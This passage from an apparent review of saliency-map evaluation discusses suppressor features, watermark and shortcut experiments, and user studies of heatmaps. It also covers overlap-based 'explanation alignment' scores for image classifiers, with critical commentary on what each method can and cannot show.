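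For $y = 1$ and $n = 3$, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and the single-feature removal test all give $(4, -3)$. Researchers disagree about whether this map is correct.

Stefan Haufe and others have argued since 2014 that highlighting suppressors can mislead. In *Feature salience*, which Haufe co-wrote, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe a condition by which a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They warn that if a network uses a watermark only to subtract it from the object underneath, a developer who sees this suppressor highlighted may mistake it for a shortcut and "correct" a network that was working well. They add that removal tests make this worse by rewarding methods that highlight suppressors.

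Others define correctness by what the model uses, as Jacovi and Goldberg do when they say an explanation should reflect the model's reasoning. On this view, a score of zero for $x_2$ would be false, because setting $x_2$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 4. The sensitivity axiom also requires a non-zero score for $x_2$ when the input is $(0, 3)$, because this input differs from the baseline only in $x_2$ and the output changes from 0 to −3. No method can satisfy both this axiom and the association condition.

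The second view better fits what a saliency map is. An attribution method receives a model, an input and an output, and these don't reveal whether $x_2$ is a suppressor. In another dataset, $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be independent and $y$ might be their difference. The best model would again be $x_1 - x_2$, with the same maps, but $x_2$ would now be informative. Telling the two cases apart requires the data. Clark and colleagues agree that the maps can't distinguish them, and they point to approaches that combine the model with a separate statistical test of each feature. Their warning still matters to anyone who reads a highlighted watermark as proof of a spurious correlation.

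Suppressors also weaken the guarantee behind label reassignment. Suppose the positive pictures have one brightened region. To tell a brightened region from a naturally bright one, a network may compare it with its surroundings. The surroundings carry no information about the label on their own, so the benchmark counts any score there as an error, even though the network uses them. Some of the 31% that SHAP put outside the altered regions could therefore be correct. This is less of a problem for a watermark, which a network can usually recognize by its shape.

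### Maps that follow what stands out

In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether maps highlight a watermark because of what a network has learned about it or because it is easy to see. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, a translucent watermark appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the balanced set, it appears on half of each. The third set has no watermarks. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, using five random starting points for each of five data splits.

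The confounded networks learned the shortcut. Given one dog and one cat, they ranked the two correctly 92% of the time on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but only 79% when the watermarks were balanced. The balanced networks scored 89% on both.

Every test picture came in two versions, with and without the watermark. The metric is the relative importance of the watermarked area $W$:

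$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ over } W}{\text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ over the whole picture}}$$

If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been clearly higher for the confounded networks. It was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for images without it, regardless of how the network had been trained. Among the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark explained between 61% and 70% of the variation in RIW for the five methods, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% or 3%. Using an edge detector's output or the raw image as the map, with no network involved, gave similar patterns.

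The maps for the third group, the networks trained without watermarks, highlighted the watermark even more than the other networks' maps did. Suppression can't explain this result, though it might explain why the balanced networks' maps highlight the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend mainly on low-level properties of the picture and are largely independent of the model.

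The comparison doesn't fully support the second part of that conclusion. A network can respond to a watermark that was absent from its training data, and the third group's accuracy fell from 90% to 87% when half of the test pictures had one, so a map that highlights the watermark could be partly right. The experiment compares the maps with the watermark's role in the training data, not with how much the watermark changed each output.

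In a further control, the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, and trained new networks. The pictures were the same and the networks were about as accurate, but the watermark now lowered the area's score under Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The same happened under Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. Reversing the encoding changes a baseline of zero from black to white, so the method's definition can explain the change, but few people reading a heatmap would expect its bright spots to depend on whether white is stored as 0 or 1.

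A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles, with similar results for every method except deconvolution. Both experiments used small convolutional networks and default settings. Neither included Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, the two methods with the fewest false positives in BAM.

Clark and colleagues also warn that conspicuous inserted features can inflate scores on known-answer tests. A method that highlights anything conspicuous will find a watermark whether or not the network uses it. BAM avoids this problem by comparing networks, because the dog is equally conspicuous in both cases and only its importance differs. A watermark test can do the same by including a network for which the watermark is irrelevant.

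### Do the results carry over?

*AttributionLab* (2023), which also uses fully synthetic data, defends such data as a controlled laboratory for examining methods before deployment. Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test such as BAM is likely to fail harder ones, though success on BAM does not guarantee correct maps for natural photographs.

This is plausible when the easy test contains a difficulty that also occurs in practice, but an artificial network can exaggerate a method's fault. Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data as their hand-built ones. On the cancellation test, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-built networks to 0.060 on the trained ones. They suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so the gradient vanishes less often. The trained networks were less accurate, which would normally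 raise the measured error.

The realism of the images may matter less than the choice of network. Hesse and colleagues tried textured birds on photographic backgrounds and found their analysis largely unaffected. Bastings and colleagues found that the ranking of methods differed between BERT and an LSTM on the same texts, much as rankings differed between image networks in the pointing game.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before interpreting the real network. The developer trains similar networks, which can share the real one's architecture, so that they are guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks that the planned method highlights it. For a chest X-ray classifier, this could mean adding a faint hospital mark to films with reassigned labels. The dry run can only cover artefacts that somebody thought to insert. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, most methods also showed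 no consistent relation between how visible an alteration was and how well they detected it, so a method that finds an obvious mark may still miss a subtle one.

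## Scoring a map by what people can do with it

A developer can use a dry run to check whether a method highlights a hospital mark on an X-ray, but not whether a radiologist who sees the highlighted mark will distrust the diagnosis. Some researchers think evaluations should test the user's response, because an explanation is always for someone. They consider a map good if it helps a person do a task better.

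### The case for testing people

Researchers use metrics such as the deletion score, where lower is better, because they expect the maps that score well to help people catch a classifier's mistakes or learn what it relies on. They can test this by giving the maps to some people and withholding them from others. If a metric's ranking of maps doesn't match how much they help people, the metric is a poor guide for that purpose, even if its definition is sensible.

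A user test also doesn't need a correct map for comparison, and it doesn't assume that the classifier relies on the object. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) spent only $70 to test Grad-CAM on 50 people, though they say the real obstacle is the time and skill needed to design such a study.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an early test in which 50 people looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

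### Accepting or rejecting a label

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested whether maps improve the joint accuracy of a person and a classifier. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked whether each label was right. Some participants saw nothing else, while others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Fong and colleagues' masking method, or the three most similar training photographs with the same label. A control group saw the output of a salient-object detector, which highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

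The test pictures were ImageNet photographs or dogs of 120 breeds. The classifier had mislabeled two thirds of them, and half of those errors occurred because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. The table gives the average accuracy per participant.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Fong and colleagues' masks | 73.9% | 56.7% |
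| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant. On the dogs, people did significantly worse with the masks and with the similar photographs than with no explanation. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group's score in the dog column.

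The results for heatmaps were better on unaltered photographs, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur in the full datasets. On ImageNet, software that accepted or rejected the classifier's labels by their confidence scored 80.8%. People who saw only the label and confidence scored 84.8%, and people who also saw heatmaps scored up to 88.8%. But people who saw the salient-object detector's heatmaps improved too, so at least part of the gain probably didn't come from information about the classifier. On the dog images, people with heatmaps did worse than the software alone.

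Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether overlap scores predict the participants' accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localization. For Grad-CAM on the dog images, and for the masks on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations are weaker evidence against overlap scores than they appear. They cover only photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes", and they can't show whether a well-placed map helps people catch an error. The design also guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of photograph and map, and measuring accuracy on so few answers adds noise that pulls the correlations towards zero.

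### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 50 people each, on Grad-CAM and three models designed to be interpretable. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were in the prediction. In another, they saw four predictions for the same picture, each with its own map, and tried to identify the correct prediction and the one the model had made. The researchers hid the class names and used many pictures of bird species, so that participants had to rely on the maps.

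| Grad-CAM | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction shown | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Chose the correct class of four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Chose the model's class of four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The first row suggests that people tend to believe a prediction when it comes with an explanation. *HIVE* attributes this to confirmation bias. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people differ greatly in how they put numbers on vague concepts. This is a fair objection to the confidence ratings, but it doesn't affect the multiple-choice results.

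When the model misidentified a bird, participants found the correct species about as often as by guessing, but they identified the model's choice more than half the time. I read this as favorable to Grad-CAM. A faithful map of a mistaken classifier should reveal what the classifier decided, and there's no reason to expect it to reveal the true species. The maps didn't help participants correct the model, which is a serious failure for users who need to do that, but they did carry information about the model.

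Overlap scores didn't predict people's answers here either. Participants' confidence had almost no correlation with the pointing game, the energy score or IoU. Showing them the true class name slightly lowered their accuracy on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name led participants to prefer maps that fell neatly on the object. Overlap scores are based on the same assumption that such maps are better, and it may have misled participants too.

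### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Simulatability is how accurately people make these predictions with the help of explanations. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, output and explanation, and predicts the model's output for an altered input.

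In the six-patch example, suppose only patch 5 is missing from the next image. Someone who has learned the contributions from Map B will correctly predict a score of 0.3, while someone who trusts Map A will predict 1.0. Both might be equally satisfied with their maps, or the second person might be more satisfied because Map A highlights the object. Their predictions can be checked against the model's score, but their trust and satisfaction only reflect how they feel about the explanation.

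There is a loophole if people can see the map while they predict. A method could highlight the top left corner whenever the model says "wolf" and the top right corner whenever it says "husky". Users would soon predict every output perfectly and learn nothing about how the model works. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, therefore showed maps only during training:

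1. Participants study five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, a map for each.
2. They predict the model's output on seven new images without maps.
3. They repeat this twice with new training images.

Each person belonged to one group only, so nobody could improve simply by repeating the task under a second condition. With $\psi^{(K)}$ for a person trained on $K$ images with maps, $\psi^{(0)}$ for one trained on the same images without maps, and $f$ for the model, the score is

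$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Colin and colleagues combine the results of three sessions into one score, and a value above 1 means that the maps helped. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested three classifiers. The first told huskies from wolves by the background, the second separated two families of leaves that look alike to a layperson, and the third, an ImageNet network, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox experiments, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help participants.

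| Map shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map, made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM users correctly predicted the biased classifier's output about 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people without maps. This is good evidence that people can learn something about a model from a map, especially since the control map didn't help. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave smaller but significant gains on the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

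The deletion score didn't predict which methods would be useful. If anything, methods that did better on deletion were slightly less useful, though this trend is uncertain with six methods per experiment. Colin and colleagues offer another explanation for the fox result. A map shows where the model's evidence is, but not what it is. If the map highlights the ears, the viewer still can't tell whether their size, shape or color mattered. This explanation fits the finding that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But that finding rests on only three pairs of classes, which differed in other ways too.

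Alqaraawi and colleagues had found a similar limit a year earlier in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice particular features that a network responds to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. The task is hard partly because each map explains one prediction, and the viewer has to work out a general rule from a handful of maps. Even an ideal reader could fail, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear maps can be identical for models that respond differently to the same change.

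### Judging a defective model

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) included a user study alongside its benchmark of dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. In the study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend the model for sale. Some models worked normally. Others had learned from wrong labels, had a randomized top layer, were given breeds they hadn't been trained on, or relied on the background.

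The normal model got median ratings of 4 with gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. The model trained on wrong labels got 1, 2 and 1 with the same methods. Testers also firmly rejected the randomized model and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from maps and rely on the predictions instead.

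For three of the four defects, this is weak evidence about the maps, because a tester who sees a poodle labeled as a beagle doesn't need a heatmap. The model that relied on the background is a better test. Its ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and the median fell by two points for two of the methods. Most testers noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected, but some still recommended the model. The maps therefore seemed to warn people about this planted defect, though not reliably. Finding a spurious correlation that nobody has thought of is harder. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely more on maps in fields where they can't judge the predictions themselves.

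### Results across tasks

The task explains part of the disagreement between these studies. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images and found that maps sometimes help, but often have no effect or do harm. They helped more often when people had to judge the model, for instance by predicting its output or finding a bias, than when they had to classify the image. The benefit was usually limited to cases where the model was wrong in tasks about the model, and to cases where the model was right in tasks about the image. The choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little, which is a problem for the field's metrics, since most of them are meant to rank methods.

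People's preference for explanations is a poor substitute for measuring their performance. According to Müller, maps often raised people's trust in a model without improving their performance. In *HIVE*, participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but lowered the rating to 3.5 after learning how they had done. They also said they would switch from a model with explanations to one without them only if it was at least 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the risk, even though the explanations had often failed to help them.

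### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compares saliency methods on users' trust and satisfaction, users' abilities, and automatic metrics. In the study, 166 people estimated an image classifier's accuracy using Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation. The groups didn't differ in trust or satisfaction, although the study was designed to detect small to medium differences and could have missed smaller ones in trust. Grad-CAM improved people's abilities most, but the automatic metrics favored guided backpropagation, whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights in 2018. Some metrics correlated with people's performance, often in a counterintuitive direction.

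Many other recent studies still ask people for their opinions of the maps. In *AIM* (2025), participants preferred the maps from the paper's own model in 70.7% of comparisons. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) had 65 graduate students rate whether a map gave them enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. A student could rate a map highly on both questions without being able to predict the model's behavior.

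Recognition tasks are more objective, but they can also fail to test whether a map shows what the model used. For *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap and a masked photograph and named the object. A map that traces the object well will score well even if the classifier relied on the background. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) set a harder task, in which 200 participants saw maps of pictures with at least two objects and judged which object each map was meant to explain. This can reveal when a method highlights the same thing whatever the target, but not when it locates the target correctly and misstates what the model used.

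In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 scans, always first without the Grad-CAM map and then with it. With the map, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. A second look at the same scan could improve both figures by itself, a problem that Colin and colleagues avoided by using separate groups.

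For text, researchers increasingly replace the person with a model. Sun trains a second model, with the same architecture as the original, to predict the original's outputs from the input and the features a map ranks highest. The score is its gain in accuracy over a version trained without the map:

$$\text{Sim} = \text{Acc}(\text{with map}) - \text{Acc}(\text{without map})$$

The second model also gets the map for the test inputs. Sun considers this safe because the highlighted words were already in the input, but the choice of words can reveal the prediction, just as a highlighted corner can. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model in this role can also bypass the explanation, in which case its accuracy isn't evidence about the map. These tests are practical to run on thousands of inputs, but they measure what a model can extract from a map, and people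 may extract less.

The newer work leaves the earlier conclusions mostly unchanged. Maps can help with some questions about a model, but neither automatic scores nor users' opinions reliably predict which maps will help.

### When people can't use a correct map

A faithful map can still fail a user test because people misread it. If a model relies on the snow next to a husky, for instance, people may take the highlighted snow for a flaw in the heatmap. A user test that finds no benefit therefore doesn't show that the map is wrong.

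Supporters of user tests can reply that a map nobody can use has no practical value, even if it is faithful. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be an entirely faithful explanation but useless to any user. This is a good reason for a hospital not to buy a heatmap tool that has failed with its own radiologists, but the failure doesn't show that the maps are unfaithful. The same maps might work with better training or a clearer display.

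Misreading also can't explain every null result, since maps sometimes contain little that would help even a careful reader. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used no human readers, so misreading played no part in their result. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, and tested whether this helped software detect a classifier's errors. Over 303,768 decisions for each of two networks, it never raised the area under the detector's curve by more than 0.011 beyond what the network's confidence alone achieved. A radiologist might still notice something in a map that a single number leaves out.

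If people do better with a map than with no explanation, that isn't enough to show that the map describes the model. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the salient-object detector helped people about as much as real attribution maps did. Comparing a map with a control map made without the model, like the one Colin and colleagues used, can rule out the possibility that the map helps for reasons unrelated to the model.

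Researchers could test whether people fail because a map is wrong or because they misread it by first showing them maps known to be correct. In the six-patch model, one group could train with Map B and another without a map. If the first group still couldn't predict the model's scores, the problem would be how people read maps or what the task demands of them. If the first group succeeded but a third group failed using an attribution method's map of the same model, the method would be the likely cause.

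## Using overlap scores to judge the model

A person can study only a few maps closely, but a classifier makes thousands of decisions, and its faults may appear in just some of them. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses overlap scores to choose which maps a person should look at. The formulas are familiar, but here they are used to judge whether the model used the features a person would use.

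Researchers often call this agreement "alignment", meaning that the model and people treat the same features as relevant to a decision. This sense of the word is unrelated to whether a model shares people's goals or values.

### Sorting decisions into patterns

Let $H$ be the features people marked and $S$ the features the map highlights. Alongside IoU, Shared Interest reports recall and precision, under the names ground truth coverage (GTC) and saliency coverage (SC):

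$$\text{GTC} = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{SC} = \frac{|S \cap H|}{|S|}$$

These two scores show how the sets differ, which IoU alone can't do. A map that covers half of a dog and nothing else has an IoU of 1/2, and so does a map that covers the whole dog plus an equal area of grass. The half-dog map has a GTC of 1/2 and an SC of 1, while the map with the grass has a GTC of 1 and an SC of 1/2. Whenever the two sets overlap at all,

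$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{GTC}} + \frac{1}{\text{SC}} - 1$$

so IoU can only be high if both coverages are.

Most attribution methods give every feature a score, so the analyst first has to cut the map down to a set. Boggust and colleagues use several rules:

- For gradient maps of images, they keep the pixels whose absolute score is more than one standard deviation above the map's mean.
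- For LIME, which scores patches of similar pixels, they keep the top five patches that count in favour of the prediction.
- For text, they add words from the highest score down until the model reaches 85% confidence in its original prediction from those words alone.

The scores depend on the cutting rule. In the six-patch example, the one-standard-deviation rule keeps only patch 5 of Map B, so all three scores are zero. Keeping the top two patches instead gives an IoU of 1/4, a GTC of 1/3 and an SC of 1/2. Rules that keep a fixed share of the picture can also cap GTC and IoU. If the map keeps 10% of the pixels and the object fills half the picture, neither score can exceed 0.2, however good the map is. Boggust and colleagues advise comparing scores only if they come from the same attribution method and the same cutting rule.

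They combine the scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gives eight patterns. The examples come from LIME maps of ImageNet photographs.

| Pattern | Scores | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | high IoU | correct | nearly all of a trailer truck highlighted |
| Sufficient subset | high SC, low GTC | correct | only the tyre of a tractor |
| Sufficient context | low IoU | correct | a helmet, for "snowmobile" |
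| Context dependent | high GTC, low SC | correct | a streetcar and its tracks |
| Confuser | high IoU | wrong | a moped classified as a motor scooter |
| Insufficient subset | high SC, low GTC | wrong | two dogs in a shopping cart, classified as "whippet" |
| Distractor | low IoU | wrong | a moped in front of a church, classified as "church" |
| Context confusion | high GTC, low SC | wrong | a trailer truck beside a field, classified as "harvester" |

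The analyst picks the cutoffs for "high" and "low" from the distribution of scores, so the same map could belong to different patterns in different datasets. Some of the pattern names also imply more than the scores can establish. "Sufficient context" suggests that the helmet was enough for the prediction, but a low IoU only means that the map and the annotation barely overlap. To test whether the helmet was enough, the analyst would have to run the model on the helmet alone.

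### A dermatologist and a researcher

Boggust and colleagues tried the patterns with a dermatologist who wanted to know whether to trust a skin cancer classifier. The classifier, a ResNet50, labeled photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign with a balanced accuracy of 82%. The human annotation was the outline of the lesion. The dermatologist spent half an hour looking through examples of each pattern and choosing what to examine next.

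The human-aligned cases made the dermatologist more confident in the model. In the context-dependent cases, the map also covered the surrounding skin. Cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion, so the dermatologist wondered whether the model had picked up changes too subtle for people to see. In the sufficient-context cases, the maps highlighted artefacts that occurred only in the benign images. The dermatologist could tolerate a few of these, but said "I would discard the model" because there were many.

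Highlighted skin and highlighted artefacts both lower the overlap score, so only a person with medical knowledge could suggest that the skin might be a real sign of cancer and the artefacts a spurious correlation.

The study is weaker as evidence about the classifier. The dermatologist's conclusion is plausible, because an artefact that appears only in benign pictures is an obvious candidate for a spurious correlation, but nobody reported covering the artefacts to see whether the predictions changed. The study also had only one participant and no comparison group, so it can't show that the patterns led to a better decision than random browsing would have. Boggust herself cautions in MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* that the technique is only as good as the saliency methods it uses.

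The second participant was a machine-learning researcher who had helped develop Sufficient Input Subsets, a method that looks for a small set of words sufficient for the model to keep its prediction. The researcher spent 45 minutes on beer reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about the beer's appearance. Most reviews had a high SC, meaning the selected words lay almost entirely within those sentences. The researcher took this as a sign that the method was working.

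In the sufficient subsets, the researcher then noticed that the model sometimes predicted a good appearance score from the word "beautiful" alone. This seemed wrong, because a general word of praise shouldn't be enough to tell appearance from other qualities of a beer. An overlap score can't detect this kind of fault, since "beautiful" was inside the marked sentences and counted as agreement. From the sufficient-context reviews, the researcher also discovered that some annotations were incomplete or wrong, and in those reviews the low score was the annotators' fault.

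Boggust and colleagues also use the procedure in reverse. A user marks any region of a picture, and the software computes a map for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and lists the classes whose maps overlap most with that region. Marking a person's hat in a photograph of an otterhound gave "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". Marking the hand gave "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", perhaps because hands often appear in pictures of these things. Boggust and colleagues treat this as a reason to investigate whether the model depends too much on hands, and such a result can't support a much stronger conclusion.

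### From a sorting tool to a grade

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, no longer need a person to look at the maps. They compute an overlap score for every image and report the average as a property of the model, next to its accuracy. If $\text{IoU}_i$ is the IoU for image $i$, and $\text{PG}_i$ is 1 for a hit in the pointing game and 0 for a miss, the explanation alignment over $N$ images is

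$$EA_{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{IoU}_i, \qquad EA_{\text{PG}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{PG}_i$$

Bang and colleagues' conference poster gives an example with five images. The IoUs are 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so $EA_{\text{IoU}}$ is their average, 0.18. The highest point hits the annotation in three of the five images, so $EA_{\text{PG}}$ is 0.6. This version of the pointing game has no 15-pixel margin and averages over images rather than over classes.

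They say the result measures how often a model makes decisions for the right reasons. That is a much larger claim than Zhang and colleagues made when they introduced the pointing game to measure how well a method locates objects.

### The assumptions trade places

A benchmark for attribution methods assumes that the model relies on the object and uses the overlap to test the map. An alignment check assumes that the map is faithful and uses the overlap to test the model. The six-patch model, which gets most of its score from a background patch, shows the difference:

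| | Energy inside the annotation | Conclusion about the map, if we trust the model | Conclusion about the model, if we trust the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A (wrong) | 1.0 | good map | relies on the object |
| Map B (correct) | 0.3 | poor map | relies mostly on the background |

Both conclusions about the map are false, because the model doesn't rely mainly on the object. The low overlap with Map B correctly shows that the model relies on the background, but with Map A the model passes the alignment check when it should fail.

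The opposite error is also possible. If the model relied on the object but the map wrongly highlighted the background, an alignment check would give a sound model a low score, while a method benchmark would correctly give the map a low score.

A low overlap score is evidence of at least one of three problems: the map misrepresents the model, the model doesn't use the marked features, or people marked the wrong features. The score alone can't show which. An alignment check therefore needs separate evidence that the map is faithful, for instance from a removal test or a known-answer test on a similar network.

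A high benchmark score doesn't show that an attribution method reflects what a model relies on. Suppose a developer picks the method with the best pointing-game score and uses it to check whether classifiers rely on the object. A method that highlights objects regardless of the model would score very well in the benchmark, and would then make every classifier appear to rely on the object.

Averaging over many images doesn't solve this problem either. Bang and colleagues argue that it accounts for one-off mistakes in the maps, and it does help if the mistakes are random. But if a method produces something like Map A for every image, the average explanation alignment will be close to perfect however many images are used.

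### A coloured square and a biased smile detector

Bang and colleagues first tested explanation alignment on models with known faults. They added a small coloured square to the top left corner of handwritten MNIST digits. Each digit had its own colour in one version, such as red for 0 and orange for 1, while the colours were random in the other. They trained a small network on each version and computed gradient maps.

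| | Network trained with random colours | Network trained with telling colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, telling colours | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Peak on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |
| Peak on the coloured square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| IoU with the coloured square | 0.001 | 0.222 |

On the data with informative colours, the network that had learned the shortcut was slightly more accurate than the other, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it. The overlap with the digit clearly separates the two networks. To use this comparison, the developer only needs to know that the network should rely on the digit, and doesn't need to suspect the square.

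The shortcut network's accuracy independently supports the maps, since it fell by more than half when the colours became random. But a network that used only colour would have fallen to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. This one still got 46% right, so it must have used the digits too, even though its map peaked on the digit in fewer than one picture in twenty. The pointing game uses only the map's peak, so it can't show how much the network depended on other features.

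The square was also easy to detect because it lay outside the annotation. If the digits themselves had been coloured, a network could have used only the colour, not the shape, and its map would still have stayed on the digit. Bang and colleagues give the natural example of a classifier that might recognize apples only because they are red, in which case all of its evidence would lie on the apple.

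In a second experiment, they used CelebA, a set of face photographs in which people with black hair are more likely to be smiling than people with blond hair. They exaggerated this link to 100 to 1 in the training data and 10 to 1 in the test data. They trained one ResNet50 to detect smiles on this skewed data and another on balanced data for comparison. They used a region around the mouth as the annotation and produced the maps with Grad-CAM.

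The biased model was 93.6% accurate on the biased test data, compared with 91.8% for the unbiased one. On balanced data, the biased model's accuracy fell to 66.2%, and in the two groups that broke the pattern it was right only 15% and 47% of the time. Its map never peaked on the mouth, while the unbiased model's map did in 26.3% of the images. The IoU was 0.005 for the biased model and 0.175 for the unbiased one.

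Bang and colleagues conclude that the biased model never relied on the mouth, but their result does not support so strong a claim. A classifier that used only hair colour would be right half of the time on the balanced data. This model did better, so it must also have used some other sign of a smile. That sign could have come from the cheeks or eyes, but the mouth may still have contributed even if the attribution never peaked there.

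The unbiased model's score of 26.3% is hard to interpret on its own. It looks good next to 0%, but a developer with only this model would see that the peak missed the mouth in nearly three quarters of the images and might suspect a bias. Bang and colleagues explain the misses by noting that people also recognize smiles from the cheeks and eyes, and they suggest using the whole face as the annotation if those features are acceptable. This is reasonable, but the developer then has to decide which features are legitimate before interpreting the score.

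### Three models with the same accuracy

The third experiment shows this dependence on the annotation more clearly. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile detector on the balanced data and compared their Grad-CAM maps with masks of five parts of the face. The table shows how often the maps' peak fell on each part. The skin mask includes most of the face, so the same peak can count in more than one column.

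| Model | Accuracy | Mouth | Nose | Eyes | Hair | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54.3% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| C | 93% | 39.0% | 29.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The models have nearly the same accuracy, but their maps are very different. A developer who checked only the mouth would have given Model B about the same score as the biased model, even though Model B was trained on balanced data and the peak of its maps almost never fell on the hair. Comparing the maps with several masks gives a much better indication of which parts of the image each model might be using.

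Bang and colleagues suggest choosing a model like B if users are likely to wear masks over their mouths, but that would be premature without another test. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and the nose is next to the mouth, so a small shift in the map could move the peak from one to the other. Covering the mouths in the test pictures and measuring the accuracy again would show whether Model B stays accurate without seeing them.

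Models also sometimes use good evidence that people don't mark. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which introduces an attribution method for models that answer questions about pictures, describes correct answers where the method's map disagreed with human attention. In one case, people attended to the players, while the map highlighted the surface and lines of the court. Those lines can identify a sport as well as the players, so *GLIMPSE* concludes that disagreement doesn't make the model's evidence invalid.

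### Comparing 195 networks

Bang and colleagues computed explanation alignment for 195 ImageNet classifiers with between 1 and 200 million parameters to learn what influences it. They used gradient maps for all of the classifiers and Grad-CAM for the 150 that contain convolutional layers. The annotations were ImageNet's bounding boxes.

$EA_{\text{IoU}}$ ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradient maps and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so one model could appear much better aligned than another just because the two were scored with different attribution methods. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks with gradient maps. Bang and colleagues attribute this to the way transformers divide an image into patches, which often makes the gradient highlight rectangular blocks. They conclude that scores from the two kinds of network aren't directly comparable.

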